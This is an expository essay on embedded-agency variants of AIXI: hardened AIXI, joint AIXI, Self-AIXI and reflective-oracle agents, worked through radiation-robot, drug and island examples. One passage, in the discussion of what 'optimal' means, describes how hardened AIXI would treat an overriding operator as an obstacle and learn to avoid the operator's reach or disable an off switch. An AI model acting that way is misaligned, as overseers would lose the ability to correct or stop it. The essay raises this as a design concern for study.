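A mentor can keep an agent away from a drug that scrambles its later choices, but the agent never finds out what the drug does. Wyeth and Hutter have devised hardened AIXI, a small change to AIXI that would let it find out, because it can learn from experience that something interferes with its actions. It then receives exactly the reward AIXI would receive if the interference were part of the environment. Hardened AIXI may also learn to avoid the anvil if its engineers first teach it the right lessons.

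### What to make of an action AIXI didn't choose

The idea came out of a disagreement between Hutter, who thought AIXI would look after its hardware, and Wyeth, who doubted it. When an electrode in someone's brain changes what they do, people infer that thinking is a physical process. Wyeth wondered whether the same experiment could lead AIXI to the same conclusion. The two disagreed for some time, until they noticed they were using slightly different definitions of AIXI.

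AIXI's definition doesn't specify what the agent does after an action it wouldn't have chosen, for example after an electrode sends "right" to the motors instead of "left". Someone has to add a rule for such histories.

The usual rule takes the record as given. Wyeth compares this to AIXI watching a clumsy friend play a video game, seeing both the buttons pressed and the screen, and then taking over the controller. AIXI has learned what the buttons do and plays on as well as it can. Because the earlier mistakes were the friend's, they give AIXI no reason to expect mistakes from itself.

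The other rule ignores the record of actions. The agent remembers its percepts and works out what it would have done at each step. Write $\pi$ for AIXI's policy, with some fixed way of breaking ties, so that it gives exactly one action for every history. The recalculated actions are

$$a^*_1=\pi(\text{empty history}),\qquad a^*_t=\pi(a^*_1e_1\dots a^*_{t-1}e_{t-1})$$

The agent computes its first action from nothing, adds the first percept from memory, computes its second action from those two, and so on up to the present. If $a'_1,a'_2,\dots$ are the actions that the motors carried out, the two agents choose

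$$\text{ordinary AIXI: }\;\pi(a'_1e_1\dots a'_{t-1}e_{t-1})\qquad\quad \text{hardened AIXI: }\;\pi(a^*_1e_1\dots a^*_{t-1}e_{t-1})$$

As long as nothing interferes, $a'$ and $a^*$ are the same and so are the agents.

Recalculation makes step $t$ take about $t$ times as long. This is a weak objection to an agent that no computer can run anyway, and Wyeth notes that hardened AIXI is in principle no harder to approximate than AIXI.

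A log of chosen commands would do the same job with less computation if the interference happened in the cable to the motors. But if radiation flipped a bit in the processor while it was choosing, the log would record the wrong command. Recalculating the command avoids this problem, provided that the memory of past percepts is intact and the current calculation is correct.

Wyeth suggests that people may ignore their own past actions in a similar way. They hear the words they speak and see their hands pick things up, but these are percepts, which both versions of AIXI also receive. The choices behind the movements are harder to find. In some psychological experiments, researchers could predict people's decisions before the people knew they had made them. Wyeth suspects that memory holds only the observable results, and that people reconstruct their choices when they look back. He says this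 argument is far from rigorous.

### The radiation robot

Wyeth (2025) explains in *Unbounded Embedded Agency* that the name "hardened AIXI" refers to radiation hardening, the protection of electronics against radiation. He illustrates the problem with an example from Samuel Alexander, in which a robot cleans up after a nuclear accident. In some rooms, the radiation can flip bits in the robot's processor and make it misbehave. Ordinary AIXI would keep going back into these rooms, each time planning to behave properly.

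Some invented numbers show why. The robot makes one decision a day. Staying out pays 0.5. Going in and turning a valve pays 1, but on 80% of the days when the robot goes in, radiation replaces the command to turn the valve with a useless one that pays 0. Going in is therefore worth 0.2 a day. Here are five days on which the robot went in:

| Day | Command computed | Command executed | Reward | Ordinary AIXI's history | Hardened AIXI's history |
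|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Turn | Idle | 0 | Idle, 0 | Turn, 0 |
| 2 | Turn | Turn | 1 | Turn, 1 | Turn, 1 |
| 3 | Turn | Idle | 0 | Idle, 0 | Turn, 0 |
| 4 | Turn | Idle | 0 | Idle, 0 | Turn, 0 |
| 5 | Turn | Idle | 0 | Idle, 0 | Turn, 0 |

Ordinary AIXI correctly concludes that turning the valve gives a reward of 1 and idling gives none. It plans to turn the valve tomorrow and expects a reward of 1, but it continues to receive 0.2 a day forever.

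On-policy convergence doesn't help because the theorem assumes that the policy determines which actions the environment receives, while in this room radiation determines most of them.

Starting out suspicious would not help ordinary AIXI for long either, although in the drug example a false belief that the dose breaks the motors could keep AIXI from taking it. If the robot believes that this room disables its motors four times out of five, it should expect the command "turn" to produce a reward only one time in five. But "turn" appears in ordinary AIXI's history only on days when the valve did turn. Each of those days divides the odds of the useful false belief by five, relative to the hypothesis that the motors always obey, so AIXI grows more confident that its motors obey and is no better off.

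Hardened AIXI sees a command that often fails. Let it have two hypotheses about the room, with equal weights: radiation replaces 80% of its commands, or only 20%. Going in is then worth 0.2 or 0.8, an average of 0.5. That is the same as staying out, so the chance to learn something tips the decision in favour of going in. Every failure multiplies the odds of heavy radiation by 4, and every success divides them by 4. After the five days in the table, the odds are 64 to 1, and the robot values going in at

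$$\frac{64}{65}\times0.2+\frac{1}{65}\times0.8\approx0.21$$

With $\gamma=0.99$, another attempt is no longer worth what it costs, and the robot stays out.

Hardened AIXI can sometimes compensate for the interference instead of avoiding it. Suppose a technician crosses two wires, so that the command "left" pulls the right lever and "right" pulls the left one. The left lever gives a reward of 1 and the right lever 0.2. Ordinary AIXI infers from its record that the left lever is better, so it computes "left", pulls the right lever, and receives 0.2 at every step. Hardened AIXI learns that the command "right" brings a reward of 1 and sends that.

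Wyeth also uses action corruption to fix another of Soares's games. An agent can take one prize from a box, or do a lot of computing to crack the box open and take all ten. But the box has a thermometer and destroys its prizes if the agent gives off too much heat. Wyeth doesn't think the original game exposes much of a problem, because an AIXI-like program that controls what its hardware computes would learn from experience how its computations affect the temperature. In his version, the heat disturbs the processor and makes the agent do things it never intended. Ordinary AIXI wouldn't learn to predict this, because it plans its decisions rather than predicting them.

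### The equivalence theorem

Wyeth proves that hardened AIXI's success with the robot isn't luck. The theorem needs a description of the interference. Let

$$f(a'_t\mid a'_{<t}\,a_t,\,e_{<t})$$

be the probability that the motors carry out $a'_t$ when the agent tries $a_t$, given everything that they have done and the agent has perceived so far. In the radioactive room, $f$ gives "turn" a probability of 0.2 and "idle" 0.8 when the robot tries to turn the valve.

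The interference can count as part of the agent. This gives the corrupted policy $f\circ\pi$, which describes what an outside observer would see the robot do:

$$(f\circ\pi)(a'_t\mid a'_{<t}e_{<t})=\sum_{a_t}f(a'_t\mid a'_{<t}a_t,e_{<t})\;\pi(a_t\mid a'_{<t}e_{<t})$$

The sum runs over everything the agent might have been trying to do.

Or the interference can count as part of the world. This gives the corrupted environment $\mu_f$, which receives the agent's intended actions, garbles them and passes them on to the true environment $\mu$:

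$$\mu_f(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})=\sum_{a'_{1:t}}\mu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a'_{1:t})\prod_{i=1}^{t}f(a'_i\mid a'_{<i}a_i,e_{<i})$$

Here the sum runs over everything the motors might have done. In Wyeth's game comparison, someone in another room has hacked the controller and sometimes changes the player's moves. To the player, these changes are part of how the game behaves.

Write $\pi_h$ for hardened AIXI. The theorem says that for any series of percepts,

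$$\sum_{a'_{1:t}}\mu^{f\circ\pi_h}(a'_{1:t}e_{1:t})=(\mu_f)^{\pi}(a^*_{1:t}e_{1:t})$$

The left side is the probability of those percepts when hardened AIXI acts in the true environment and something corrupts its actions. The right side is their probability when AIXI acts in the corrupted environment and nothing touches AIXI at all. The proof is short:

1. Take one series of executed actions $a'_{1:t}$ along with the percepts. Its probability on the left side is $\mu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a'_{1:t})$ times the probability that the corrupted policy produces each action in turn.
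2. Hardened AIXI has only one action that it could be trying at step $i$, the recalculated $a^*_i$. The sum in the corrupted policy therefore has a single non-zero term, $f(a'_i\mid a'_{<i}a^*_i,e_{<i})$.
3. Put these terms into the product and add up over all series of executed actions. The result is $\mu_f(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a^*_{1:t})$, by the definition of the corrupted environment.
4. In the corrupted environment, AIXI responds to these percepts with exactly the actions $a^*_{1:t}$. So this is also the probability on the right side.

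Suppose the robot spends two days in the room and receives rewards of 0 and then 1. Suppose also that radiation can produce two useless commands, "idle" and "spin", with probability 0.4 each. The motors could have idled and then turned the valve, with probability $0.4\times0.2=0.08$, or spun and then turned it, also with probability 0.08, for a total of 0.16. In the corrupted environment, the command "turn" fails with probability 0.8 and then works with probability 0.2, which also gives 0.16.

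The proof would fail for ordinary AIXI at step 2, because its attempt today depends on what the motors did yesterday. The idling and spinning histories might therefore lead to different attempts even with the same percepts, and there would then be no single series of intended actions to put into $\mu_f$.

Since the percepts have the same probabilities on both sides and include the rewards, the values are equal as well:

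$$V^{f\circ\pi_h}_\mu=V^{\pi}_{\mu_f}$$

The robot in the example could learn only from its rewards. Wyeth adds a corollary for an agent whose percepts also show which action its body carried out, as if it could see itself in a mirror. In effect, the environment sometimes changes the agent's actions, and the agent can see when this happens.

### What "optimal" means here

Wyeth concludes that hardened AIXI deals optimally with any corruption a program can compute. The result is optimal only in a narrow sense, because the theorem guarantees no more than AIXI itself can achieve in the corrupted environment. The theorem applies to every deterministic policy, so the hardened version of a policy that bumps into walls does just as well as the original would in that environment.

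The radiation robot can show what that leaves out. Suppose the room is nearly safe after all, and radiation replaces only 20% of the commands. With the two hypotheses above, the robot gives up once its failures outnumber its successes by three. The probability of ever reaching that point is

$$\left(\frac{0.2}{0.8}\right)^3=\frac1{64}\approx1.6\%$$

In that case the robot stays out forever and earns 0.5 a day when it could earn 0.8. AIXI was already prone to stop exploring too soon, and hardening doesn't change that. Hardening also doesn't remove the dogmatic priors from *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, which can keep AIXI on almost any policy by making it expect hell if it deviates. And if the robot's first visit to a room destroys it, hardened AIXI learns no more from this than any other agent would.

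The restriction to corruption that a program can compute also matters. If no program can compute $f$, the corrupted environment may not be among AIXI's hypotheses, and the theorem then shows only that the agent will do as well as AIXI does in a world it can't represent. One of Bensinger's examples, a magnet that wipes AIXI's memories, may be such a case. If the magnet leaves everything else in working order, the machine afterwards runs AIXI from an empty history, and predicting what it will do requires computing AIXI. A magnet that leaves the machine twitching at random is much easier for AIXI to represent.

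Wyeth's $f$ also can't describe interference that depends on the agent's whole policy, because $f$ depends only on the history and the action the agent is currently attempting. For example, it can't describe the supervisor in Langlois and Everitt's experiment, who first tests the policy in a simulation.

A designer may also not want an agent to be this good at handling interference. Langlois and Everitt say an agent has an adversarial state incentive if it prefers situations in which less interferes with its actions, for example because it has disabled its off switch. Q-learning lacks this incentive because it ignores such interference, but hardened AIXI has it. Hardened AIXI treats an operator who overrides its commands and lowers its reward as the same kind of obstacle as radiation. An agent that learns to stay out of the radioactive room will also learn to stay out of the operator's reach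 if that increases its reward.

### From harmless tampering to the anvil

Hardened AIXI can learn from interference it survives, but an anvil would destroy it before it could learn. Wyeth answers that engineers can first teach the agent with smaller accidents.

Xia had similarly proposed, in *The Problem with AIXI*, a long training phase of barely safe hardware changes, such as a magnet on one fuse that slows the right arm. Ordinary AIXI could learn from a slow arm, because the arm is part of its environment. But if the magnet changed which command reached the arm, ordinary AIXI would record the changed command as though a friend had pressed the button, whereas hardened AIXI would notice that its body hadn't done what it had chosen.

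In Wyeth's argument, engineers show AIXI a lot of data about the outside world and tamper with its hardware, without lasting damage, before it controls any powerful machinery. Hardened AIXI then needs hypotheses that predict both the outside world and the effects of the tampering. A program that predicts the outside world already needs the laws of physics, and applying them to AIXI's computer as well takes little extra code. A program with a separate rule for each electrode and magnet would be longer, so the hypotheses that gain weight are corrupted environments $\mu_f$ in which $\mu$ is ordinary physics and $f$ is the physics of AIXI's own circuits. These hypotheses still apply when the circuits are destroyed, so they predict that a falling anvil would permanently interfere with AIXI's actions, perhaps with no reward ever after.

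The tampering doesn't have to make AIXI certain of this. In the earlier example, where a lever gave a reward of 0.5 and a button might give 1, the agent left the button alone once a little over 9 percentage points of weight had moved from "harmless" to "ends all reward". If we replace the button with an anvil, the training has to shift only that much weight.

AIXI learns that its commands have to pass through the computer on their way to the motors. It still doesn't believe that they come from the computer, because in all of its hypotheses they enter from outside.

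#### Where do the commands enter?

Bensinger's objection also applies here. Simpler rival programs could match the physical account until the first serious damage, though the tampering makes such programs harder to write.

Suppose the engineers have tampered only with the board that drives the motors. A program that models AIXI's commands as entering the world at the cable between the processor and that board would predict all the tampering correctly. It would also predict that AIXI could lose the processor and still control the robot, as long as the cable survived. If the engineers then disturb the processor's output stage, they refute this program, and any program that still fits must place the entry point further back. Each successful test moves the entry point deeper into the machine, but some part always remains undisturbed.

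Where AIXI's commands enter the hardware hardly matters for the anvil. The anvil flattens the processor, the board and the cable together, so the commands would be lost at any entry point. The entry point matters more for a fault in one deep component.

#### What would a robot without control earn?

The training also has a gap that more tampering wouldn't close. It teaches AIXI that it can lose control of its body, so AIXI will avoid the anvil only if it expects an uncontrolled body to earn little. A robot that has to pull a lever for its reward will earn nothing after the anvil falls. But the radiation robot gets 0.5 a day for staying out of a room, and a wrecked robot also stays out. A program that simulates the laboratory and reads the reward from a counter outside the robot could predict 0.5 a day forever, because nothing in the program requires a working computer to receive the reward.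 Under that hypothesis, AIXI would lose only the chance to earn more than 0.5 a day.

Hardened AIXI can learn that something may alter its actions, but it doesn't learn from recalculation that something may end its percepts. It has to learn that in the ways already available to AIXI. A designer can reduce the danger by rewarding the robot only for work, or by running the reward signal through hardware that the anvil would crush.

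#### What the argument assumes

Wyeth acknowledges that engineers have to supervise the agent's early life, much as parents supervise a child's, and know which kinds of tampering are harmless. They also have to vary the tampering, because if an engineer's hand caused every disturbance, AIXI might learn to be wary only of hands.

The corollary assumes that the agent can unambiguously identify each action its body executes from its percepts. A camera pointed at a robot arm may come close to this. For a program that sends messages over a network or rewrites its own files, someone would have to build a way for it to observe its executed actions, and interference that also falsified those observations would go unnoticed until it affected the reward.

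Finally, the argument requires that someone has built a very good physical approximation of AIXI. Wyeth says the argument is well supported only for such a machine, since he has said little about what weaker approximations would do. Unlike the theorem, which is exact and concerns the ideal agent, the argument about the anvil relies on estimates of how long certain programs would be, and nobody has made these estimates precise. Still, it does give AIXI evidence that it wouldn't otherwise have had, which the earlier arguments about twins and mirrors couldn't guarantee.

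### When does AIXI believe that it has free will?

If AIXI learns this much about its hardware, it might conclude that its commands have no effect and that it is a passive observer. The processor's circuits determine what the robot does, whether or not anyone tampers with them, so a program that simulated the circuits could predict every movement without using AIXI's commands.

Wyeth argues that hardened AIXI would usually avoid this conclusion, because the belief that its commands work makes better predictions. Suppose AIXI can see which of several actions its body carries out. According to the "control" hypothesis, the body does what AIXI commands unless someone is tampering. According to the "passive" hypothesis, the body does what the simulated circuits do. The circuits are complicated, so suppose the simulation gives the actual movement a probability of only 0.9 at each step. Hardened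 AIXI knows its recalculated command for certain, so the control hypothesis gives the movement a probability of 1. After 100 steps without tampering, the evidence for control is

$$100\times\log_2\frac{1}{0.9}\approx15\text{ bits}$$

or odds of about 38,000 to 1.

During tampering, the physics of the electrode is a better guide to the movement than the command, which predicts it poorly. AIXI's class also contains programs that predict from the command when the hardware is undisturbed and from physics when it isn't, and these predict best. In Wyeth's summary, hardened AIXI "believes it has free will exactly when it has free will."

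Ordinary AIXI can't make this distinction, because its history contains the executed actions. Its body always appears to have taken the recorded actions, even during brain surgery, so AIXI continues to believe it is in control.

#### If physics predicts perfectly

The 15-bit figure depends on AIXI's choices being hard to predict, which won't always be true. A robot that turns the same valve every morning is easy to predict without any knowledge of its circuits. If a simple rule predicts each movement with probability 0.999, then 100 steps give only 0.14 bits of evidence for control. The total evidence can also be limited. If some 200-bit program predicts all of AIXI's choices correctly, a passive hypothesis can include that program and become about 200 bits longer, so the evidence for control over that hypothesis never exceeds about 200 bits.

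The control hypothesis may also start with a lower prior probability, because it has to specify where AIXI's commands enter the world and the passive hypothesis doesn't. The thought experiment in *AIXI and Existential Despair* connects the agent to a lawful universe by one input wire and one output wire, and allows 10,000 bits for describing the signals on both. If half of these bits are for the output wire, the passive hypothesis starts with a 5,000-bit advantage. At 0.15 bits per step, the control hypothesis needs about 33,000 steps to catch up. If physics predicts perfectly, the control hypothesis never catches up, and the odds stay where they started, as they did for the delivery robot and the south door. Settling the question would take an action that the circuits don't produce, and AIXI's body can't perform one.

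This might not affect AIXI's choice. Under the passive hypothesis, nothing AIXI does makes any difference, so all its actions have the same value. The hypothesis therefore adds the same amount to every option, and the choice depends on the remaining hypotheses. For example, the passive hypothesis could have a weight of 0.999 and the control hypothesis 0.001. If turning the valve is worth 1 and waiting is worth 0.5 under the control hypothesis, turning the valve still has the higher expected value, by 0.0005.

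Other hypotheses besides control remain. One might be that the circuits determine everything the body does, but that AIXI will get a reward of 1 for ever if it once sends some command it has never used. This program doesn't need the output wire. It is the passive program plus a rule of perhaps 50 bits, so it starts 4,950 bits ahead of control, and with perfect physics it keeps that lead. AIXI would send the unused command and, when nothing happened, turn to the next hypothesis of the same kind. This may be one way to get the erratic behaviour that *AIXI and Existential Despair* predicts.

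Imperfect physics also protects the agent here, because the superstitions rely on the same simulation and lose the same 15 bits every 100 steps. Wyeth also points out that no program can simulate a brain that runs AIXI exactly. A real machine that approximates AIXI is computable, but it wouldn't have enough computing power to simulate itself in full while running. The remaining risk comes from choices so routine that a rule needing little computation can predict them. Engineers might do well to give the agent varied work before it settles into a routine.

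In a footnote, Wyeth states the more general assumption that any easily described theory has a reasonable prior weight, and that AIXI will eventually act on it if it helps with prediction. This is plausible for the movements AIXI sees, but less safe for theories that differ only about actions AIXI never takes, for the same reasons that kept the robot away from the south door.

### Observers, approximations and upgrades

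Wyeth doesn't claim that hardened AIXI solves every problem of an embedded agent. The agent learns about its place in the world only through side-channels, which are ways the environment affects it other than by sending percepts, such as radiation in the processor. If no side-channel ever disturbed its performance, it might never consider that it is part of the universe, however many computers it saw. Wyeth isn't sure whether this is true, and he can't think of a case where it would cause trouble in practice.

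Wyeth does think that hardened AIXI is inherently incapable of anthropic reasoning, which draws conclusions from the fact that one exists as an observer, or as one observer among many. Such reasoning could have helped the surviving robots at the risky machines. Each might have reasoned that every survivor remembers a long life, however many others have died. Wyeth leaves open whether the lack of such reasoning is a practical defect or only a philosophical one.

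A change in computing power is a harder case. A real machine will only approximate AIXI's choices, and the approximation will improve if the machine gets a faster processor. Suppose the robot chose "left" yesterday with its old processor. Today, with a new one, it reworks yesterday's percepts and finds that it should have chosen "right". Its recalculated history now contains "right", but its camera recorded a left turn, so it looks to the robot as if something altered its action.

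If this happens often, the robot may notice that its actions were "altered" more with the slow processor than with the fast one, and conclude that it should get an even faster one. That would answer Bensinger's complaint that AIXI can't see the point of an upgrade, even though the robot still wouldn't know that the processor does its thinking. Wyeth suspects that some approximations would behave like this but hasn't been able to prove it, because the approximations might not converge in an orderly way. He agrees with a reader that damage may be easier to understand than an increase in intelligence, and considers it an open question whether hardened AIXI would pursue more computing power.

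Recalculation could also mislead such a machine. Each upgrade may change what the agent calculates it would have done, and so change the history it learns from. If the robot had no camera, it would pair the new "right" with a reward it had earned by going left. Its faster processor would then improve its planning, but the robot would be planning from false evidence.

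## Would it help if the agent predicted its own actions?

Hardened AIXI can learn that something alters its commands, but it still plans as if it will choose every later command well. An agent could instead predict its later actions from experience, as it does percepts, and choose only the present action. This helps with drugs and upgrades, which change how the agent will choose. But such an agent may turn down a good plan because it doesn't expect to carry it out, and if it never starts, it may never learn that it would have finished.

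### Choosing one action at a time

AIXI's formula contains a maximum for every future step. The alternative keeps only the first one:

$$a_t\in\arg\max_{a}Q_\xi(h_{<t},a),\qquad Q_\xi(h_{<t},a)=(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_\xi\Big[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma^{\,k-t}r_k\;\Big|\;h_{<t}\,a\Big]$$

Here $\xi$ assigns probabilities to whole histories, including the actions. For each possible current action, the agent uses $\xi$ to predict everything that follows, including its own later actions. It values later rewards as much as AIXI does, but doesn't assume that it will pick the best action at every later step.

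The drug example shows the difference. Once the agent takes the drug, a coin toss decides every later choice between a lever that gives a reward of 0.8 and a useless button. AIXI takes the drug because it plans to keep pulling the lever, and so values the drug at 0.82. An agent that correctly predicts it will choose by coin toss gives the drug its true value, 0.46, and refuses it.

An upgrade makes sense to this agent too. Suppose one of two levers gives a reward of 1 and the other gives nothing, and the agent picks the better one 60% of the time. A new processor would raise this to 90%, but installing it takes ten steps without reward. At $\gamma=0.99$, the upgrade is worth $0.99^{10}\times0.9\approx0.81$, compared with 0.6 without it. The agent still needs a hypothesis that predicts how the processor will change its choices.

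Predicting actions also removes the barrier that Bensinger described. A hypothesis that simulates the laboratory can now take the actions from the simulated motor cable instead of receiving them from outside, so the actions stop when an anvil crushes the simulated computer. The agent's behaviour is then evidence about its hardware. If the simulation gives each action the agent takes a probability of 0.9, and a rival hypothesis treats the actions as coin tosses, each action multiplies the odds in favour of the simulation by 1.8.

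### Joint AIXI

The most direct way to build such an agent is to apply AIXI's kind of prediction to the whole sequence of actions and percepts. Wyeth and Hutter call the result joint AIXI. The change is only partial, because joint AIXI predicts actions and percepts together but still plans by maximizing over actions at every future step.

Its beliefs differ from AIXI's in one important way. After an action, and before the next percept arrives, the weight of a hypothesis $\nu$ is

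$$w_\nu(h_{<t}a_t)=w_\nu\,\frac{\nu(h_{<t}a_t)}{\xi(h_{<t}a_t)}$$

so a hypothesis gains weight if it predicted the action well. Suppose one hypothesis gave the agent a 0.9 chance of pressing a button, another gave it 0.3, and both had equal weight. Pressing the button moves the weights to 0.75 and 0.25 at once. For AIXI, the press itself would be evidence for neither.

This matters when an agent meets a copy of itself, which was Yudkowsky's example in 2003. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* discusses a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player 2, mutual defection gives each 1, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 3 while the cooperator gets 0. If the agent gives probability $p$ to the other player making the same choice, the expected value of cooperating is $2p$ and that of defecting is $p+3(1-p)$, so cooperation is better if $p$ is above 0.75.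 An agent that learns from its own actions can reach such a $p$, because its choice is evidence about what a machine running the same program will do. A simplicity prior helps, since one program can describe both players.

But joint AIXI has trouble learning even very simple environments. In one, the agent sends 0 or 1 and receives the same number as its reward. Wyeth and Hutter adapt a theorem on sequence prediction to show that for some series of actions, joint AIXI's predictor never converges to this rule. The probability it assigns to the whole series of percepts, given the actions, goes to zero. AIXI's mixture can't fail this way, because it always gives the percepts at least a fixed fraction of their true probability.

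A predictor can miss such an obvious pattern because its hypotheses are also scored on how well they predict actions. Suppose one hypothesis has the right rule for percepts but predicts actions no better than a coin toss, so it gives each step a probability of $0.5\times1=0.5$. Another predicts actions better but percepts worse, and gives each step a probability of $0.9\times0.8=0.72$. After 20 steps, the second hypothesis's probability relative to the first has grown by a factor of about 1,470.

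This would do no lasting harm if the class also contained a hypothesis with the second one's predictions of actions and the first one's rule for percepts. That hypothesis would give each step probability 0.9 and overtake both. Such a combination always exists for hypotheses whose conditional probabilities a program can compute. But the class also contains hypotheses whose probabilities a program can only approximate from below, and a program may not be able to approximate their predictions for single actions even in that way. Joint AIXI therefore can't always combine one hypothesis's predictions of actions with another's predictions of percepts.

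The theorem lets an adversary choose the actions, and no program could produce the series of actions it requires. Wyeth and Hutter allow this because joint AIXI, like AIXI, is harder to compute than any of its hypotheses, so they have no useful guarantee about what it will do. They don't know whether joint AIXI would ever choose such a series itself. The result shows that the usual proof of learning doesn't work for this agent, but not that the agent would fail in practice.

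Wyeth and Hutter also give a partial repair. At each step, joint AIXI's probabilities for the next symbol may add up to less than 1, so they divide each one by the total to make the sum 1. With this change, the predictor's probability for the actual next percept goes to 1 in every deterministic environment in the class, whatever actions the agent takes, as long as percepts keep coming. This result covers the copying environment but not a lever that gives a reward with probability 0.7. They think an extension to random environments is unlikely, but leave the question open.

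### Self-AIXI

Another design keeps the two kinds of prediction separate. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) proposed Self-AIXI, which has one mixture $\xi$ over environments and another, $\zeta$, over policies it might be following. The agent updates the environment weights from its percepts and the policy weights from its actions. At each step, it takes the action with the highest value, assuming that $\zeta$ will choose all later actions.

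Self-AIXI is meant to replace planning with learning. AIXI recomputes its whole plan after every percept and reuses none of its earlier work. Game-playing programs such as MuZero avoid some of this computation by training a network to predict the moves their search will select. Self-AIXI is an idealised version of this approach.

Suppose Self-AIXI has the 0.8 lever and the useless button, with $\gamma=0.9$, and at first predicts that it will choose each with probability 0.5. Pulling the lever now has an estimated value of $0.1\times0.8+0.9\times0.4=0.44$, and pressing the button has an estimated value of 0.36, so it pulls the lever. It keeps pulling the lever, and $\zeta$ learns to predict this. When $\zeta$ gives the lever a probability of 0.99, the estimated value of pulling it rises to about 0.79. In longer tasks, the agent repeatedly improves on its predicted behaviour by one step and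 then learns to predict the improved behaviour.

In experiments, a computable approximation of Self-AIXI outperformed an approximation of AIXI in three environments and matched it in two. There is also a proof that Self-AIXI's expected value approaches AIXI's, but it relies on two assumptions that are hard to satisfy.

One is that Self-AIXI's own policy belongs to the class of policies it considers. Catt and colleagues gave no example of a class for which this is true. The other concerns actions the agent doesn't take. Let $\Delta(h)$ be the shortfall after history $h$, meaning the difference between the best value attainable under $\xi$ and the value the agent predicts for itself. In the version given in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, the agent is "sensibly off-policy" if, from some step on,

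$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_a\sum_e\xi(e\mid ha)\,\Delta(hae)\Big]\;\le\;(1+\alpha)\;\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(hae)\big],\qquad 1+\alpha<\frac1\gamma$$

The left side takes the next action to be whichever leads to the largest shortfall, while the right side uses the action the agent predicts it will take. The condition therefore requires the agent's predictions about itself to be almost as good after an unusual action as after a usual one. The left side can exceed the right by at most 11% when $\gamma=0.9$ and about 1% when $\gamma=0.99$.

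The proof needs this condition because Self-AIXI checks only the effect of changing one action at a time. Suppose that at every step its predicted behaviour comes within $\beta$ of the best it could do with such a change. Under the condition, its total shortfall is at most $\beta/(1-\gamma(1+\alpha))$. With $\gamma=0.9$ and $\alpha=0.05$, this is about $18\beta$, and $\beta$ shrinks to zero as the agent learns to predict itself. Without the condition, a large shortfall could remain after an action that the agent never takes.

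Catt and colleagues conjectured that Self-AIXI meets the condition except in some exotic classes of environments. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* reports a proof that Self-AIXI fails to meet it for the kind of mixtures AIXI uses, which a universal agent would need.

### Sink or swim

An agent on an island wants to reach a better island nearby. It swims well, so it should jump in and swim across. But once in the water, it could also choose to sink and drown. Wyeth credits this example to a colleague who writes as Diffractor.

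Let staying give a reward of 0.6 at every step, with $\gamma=0.99$. Jumping gives 0 for one step. If the agent then swims, it gets 1 at every step from then on, and if it sinks, it gets 0 forever. AIXI plans to jump and swim, which is worth 0.99. An agent that predicts its own actions, and thinks it will swim with probability $s$, values the jump at $0.99\,s$. It jumps only if $s$ is above about 0.61.

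Suppose $s$ is 0.5 because the agent gives equal weight to two policies it might be following. Both stay on the island, but in the water one would swim and the other would sink. As long as the agent stays on the island, both predict its actions equally well, so $s$ never changes. The delivery robot made the same mistake about the south door, but this agent knows everything about the island, the water and the reward, and is wrong only about what it would do in the water. If someone pushed it in, it would compare the two actions, see that swimming is better, and swim.

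The example breaks the condition in the convergence proof. After a jump, the best attainable value is 1 and the agent predicts 0.5, a shortfall of 0.5. After staying, the best attainable value is 0.99 and the agent predicts 0.6, a shortfall of 0.39. The first shortfall is 28% larger than the second, but the condition allows at most 1%.

A designer could get the agent off the island by making it assume that it will always choose well, but the same assumption makes AIXI take the drug. Wyeth suspects that some trade-off of this kind is unavoidable. Before trying either action, the agent has to expect that it will pick the best available action after jumping into the water, but lose that ability after taking the drug. It could do so if it understood what kind of agent it is, which requires its hypotheses to include the agent itself.

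### Reflective oracles

Adding an agent to its own hypothesis class is hard. If a designer adds the agent's current policy, the mixture changes. The agent may then choose differently, so it may no longer follow the policy the designer added.

A reflective oracle is a hypothetical device that avoids this chase. A machine can ask it whether another machine, with access to the same oracle, outputs 1 with probability greater than some number $q$. The oracle answers correctly if the probability is above or below $q$, and may answer at random if it is exactly $q$.

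The oracle's random answers prevent contradictions. Suppose a machine queries the oracle about whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. A fixed yes or no would be wrong. But if the oracle returns yes half the time, the machine outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, so both answers are allowed.

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proved in 2015 that reflective oracles exist as mathematical objects, and used them to define a version of AIXI whose hypotheses can include agents like itself. Later work showed that a program can approximate one such oracle by making guesses that eventually settle. Wyeth and Hutter point out that this makes reflective AIXI easier to approximate than anyone has shown AIXI to be. But it still has unlimited computing power, so they consider it unclear how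 it would treat improvements to itself. The calculation above, in which a better processor raised the agent's success from 60% to 90%, applies only to an agent that sometimes chooses badly for lack of computation, which reflective AIXI never does.

Wyeth combines the oracle with one-step choice in an agent he calls self-reflective AIXI. Like joint AIXI, it has a single mixture over whole histories, but its hypotheses are machines with access to a reflective oracle. Such a machine can also compute the agent's own policy if the agent breaks ties at random. The history is therefore no longer chosen by an outside adversary. On-policy convergence now covers the agent's actions as well as its percepts, so the agent learns to predict both.

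The oracle also solves the problem of combining hypotheses, because any policy and any environment in the class fit together into a new hypothesis that is also in the class. Wyeth shows that a joint mixture and a pair of separate mixtures like Self-AIXI's then assign every history the same probability up to a constant factor. An agent that starts out treating itself as part of the world can therefore learn that it is separate, and one that starts out with separate beliefs about itself and the world can more or less learn that it is part of the world. The constant factor matters little for predicting what keeps happening, but it can determine what the agent predicts about an action it never takes.

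#### Radiation and crossed wires

On 80% of the days in the radioactive room, radiation replaced the robot's command to turn a valve. Self-reflective AIXI can cope with this without a recalculated history. Suppose the robot first decides whether to enter, and then what to do inside. Its record shows that it has mostly idled once inside, so at the door it predicts that it will probably idle again. It therefore values entering at about 0.2 and chooses to stay out, which is worth 0.5, whereas ordinary AIXI never learns to stay out.

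It does worse than hardened AIXI if a technician has crossed the wires to the two levers. Like ordinary AIXI, it learns from its record that pulling the left lever is better and selects "left", so it receives 0.2 at every step instead of the 1 that hardened AIXI gets by sending "right". Wyeth still thinks selecting "left" is reasonable, because a decision theory should specify which action the agent wants if it is in control.

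He also gives conditions under which the agent's choices become nearly optimal in the long run despite the interference. The environment and the interference must both be computable with the oracle, and the interference must always leave every action at least some fixed chance of happening. He admits that this last condition builds in exploration. It ensures that the agent sees what each action does, and also that any action that drops an anvil will eventually happen.

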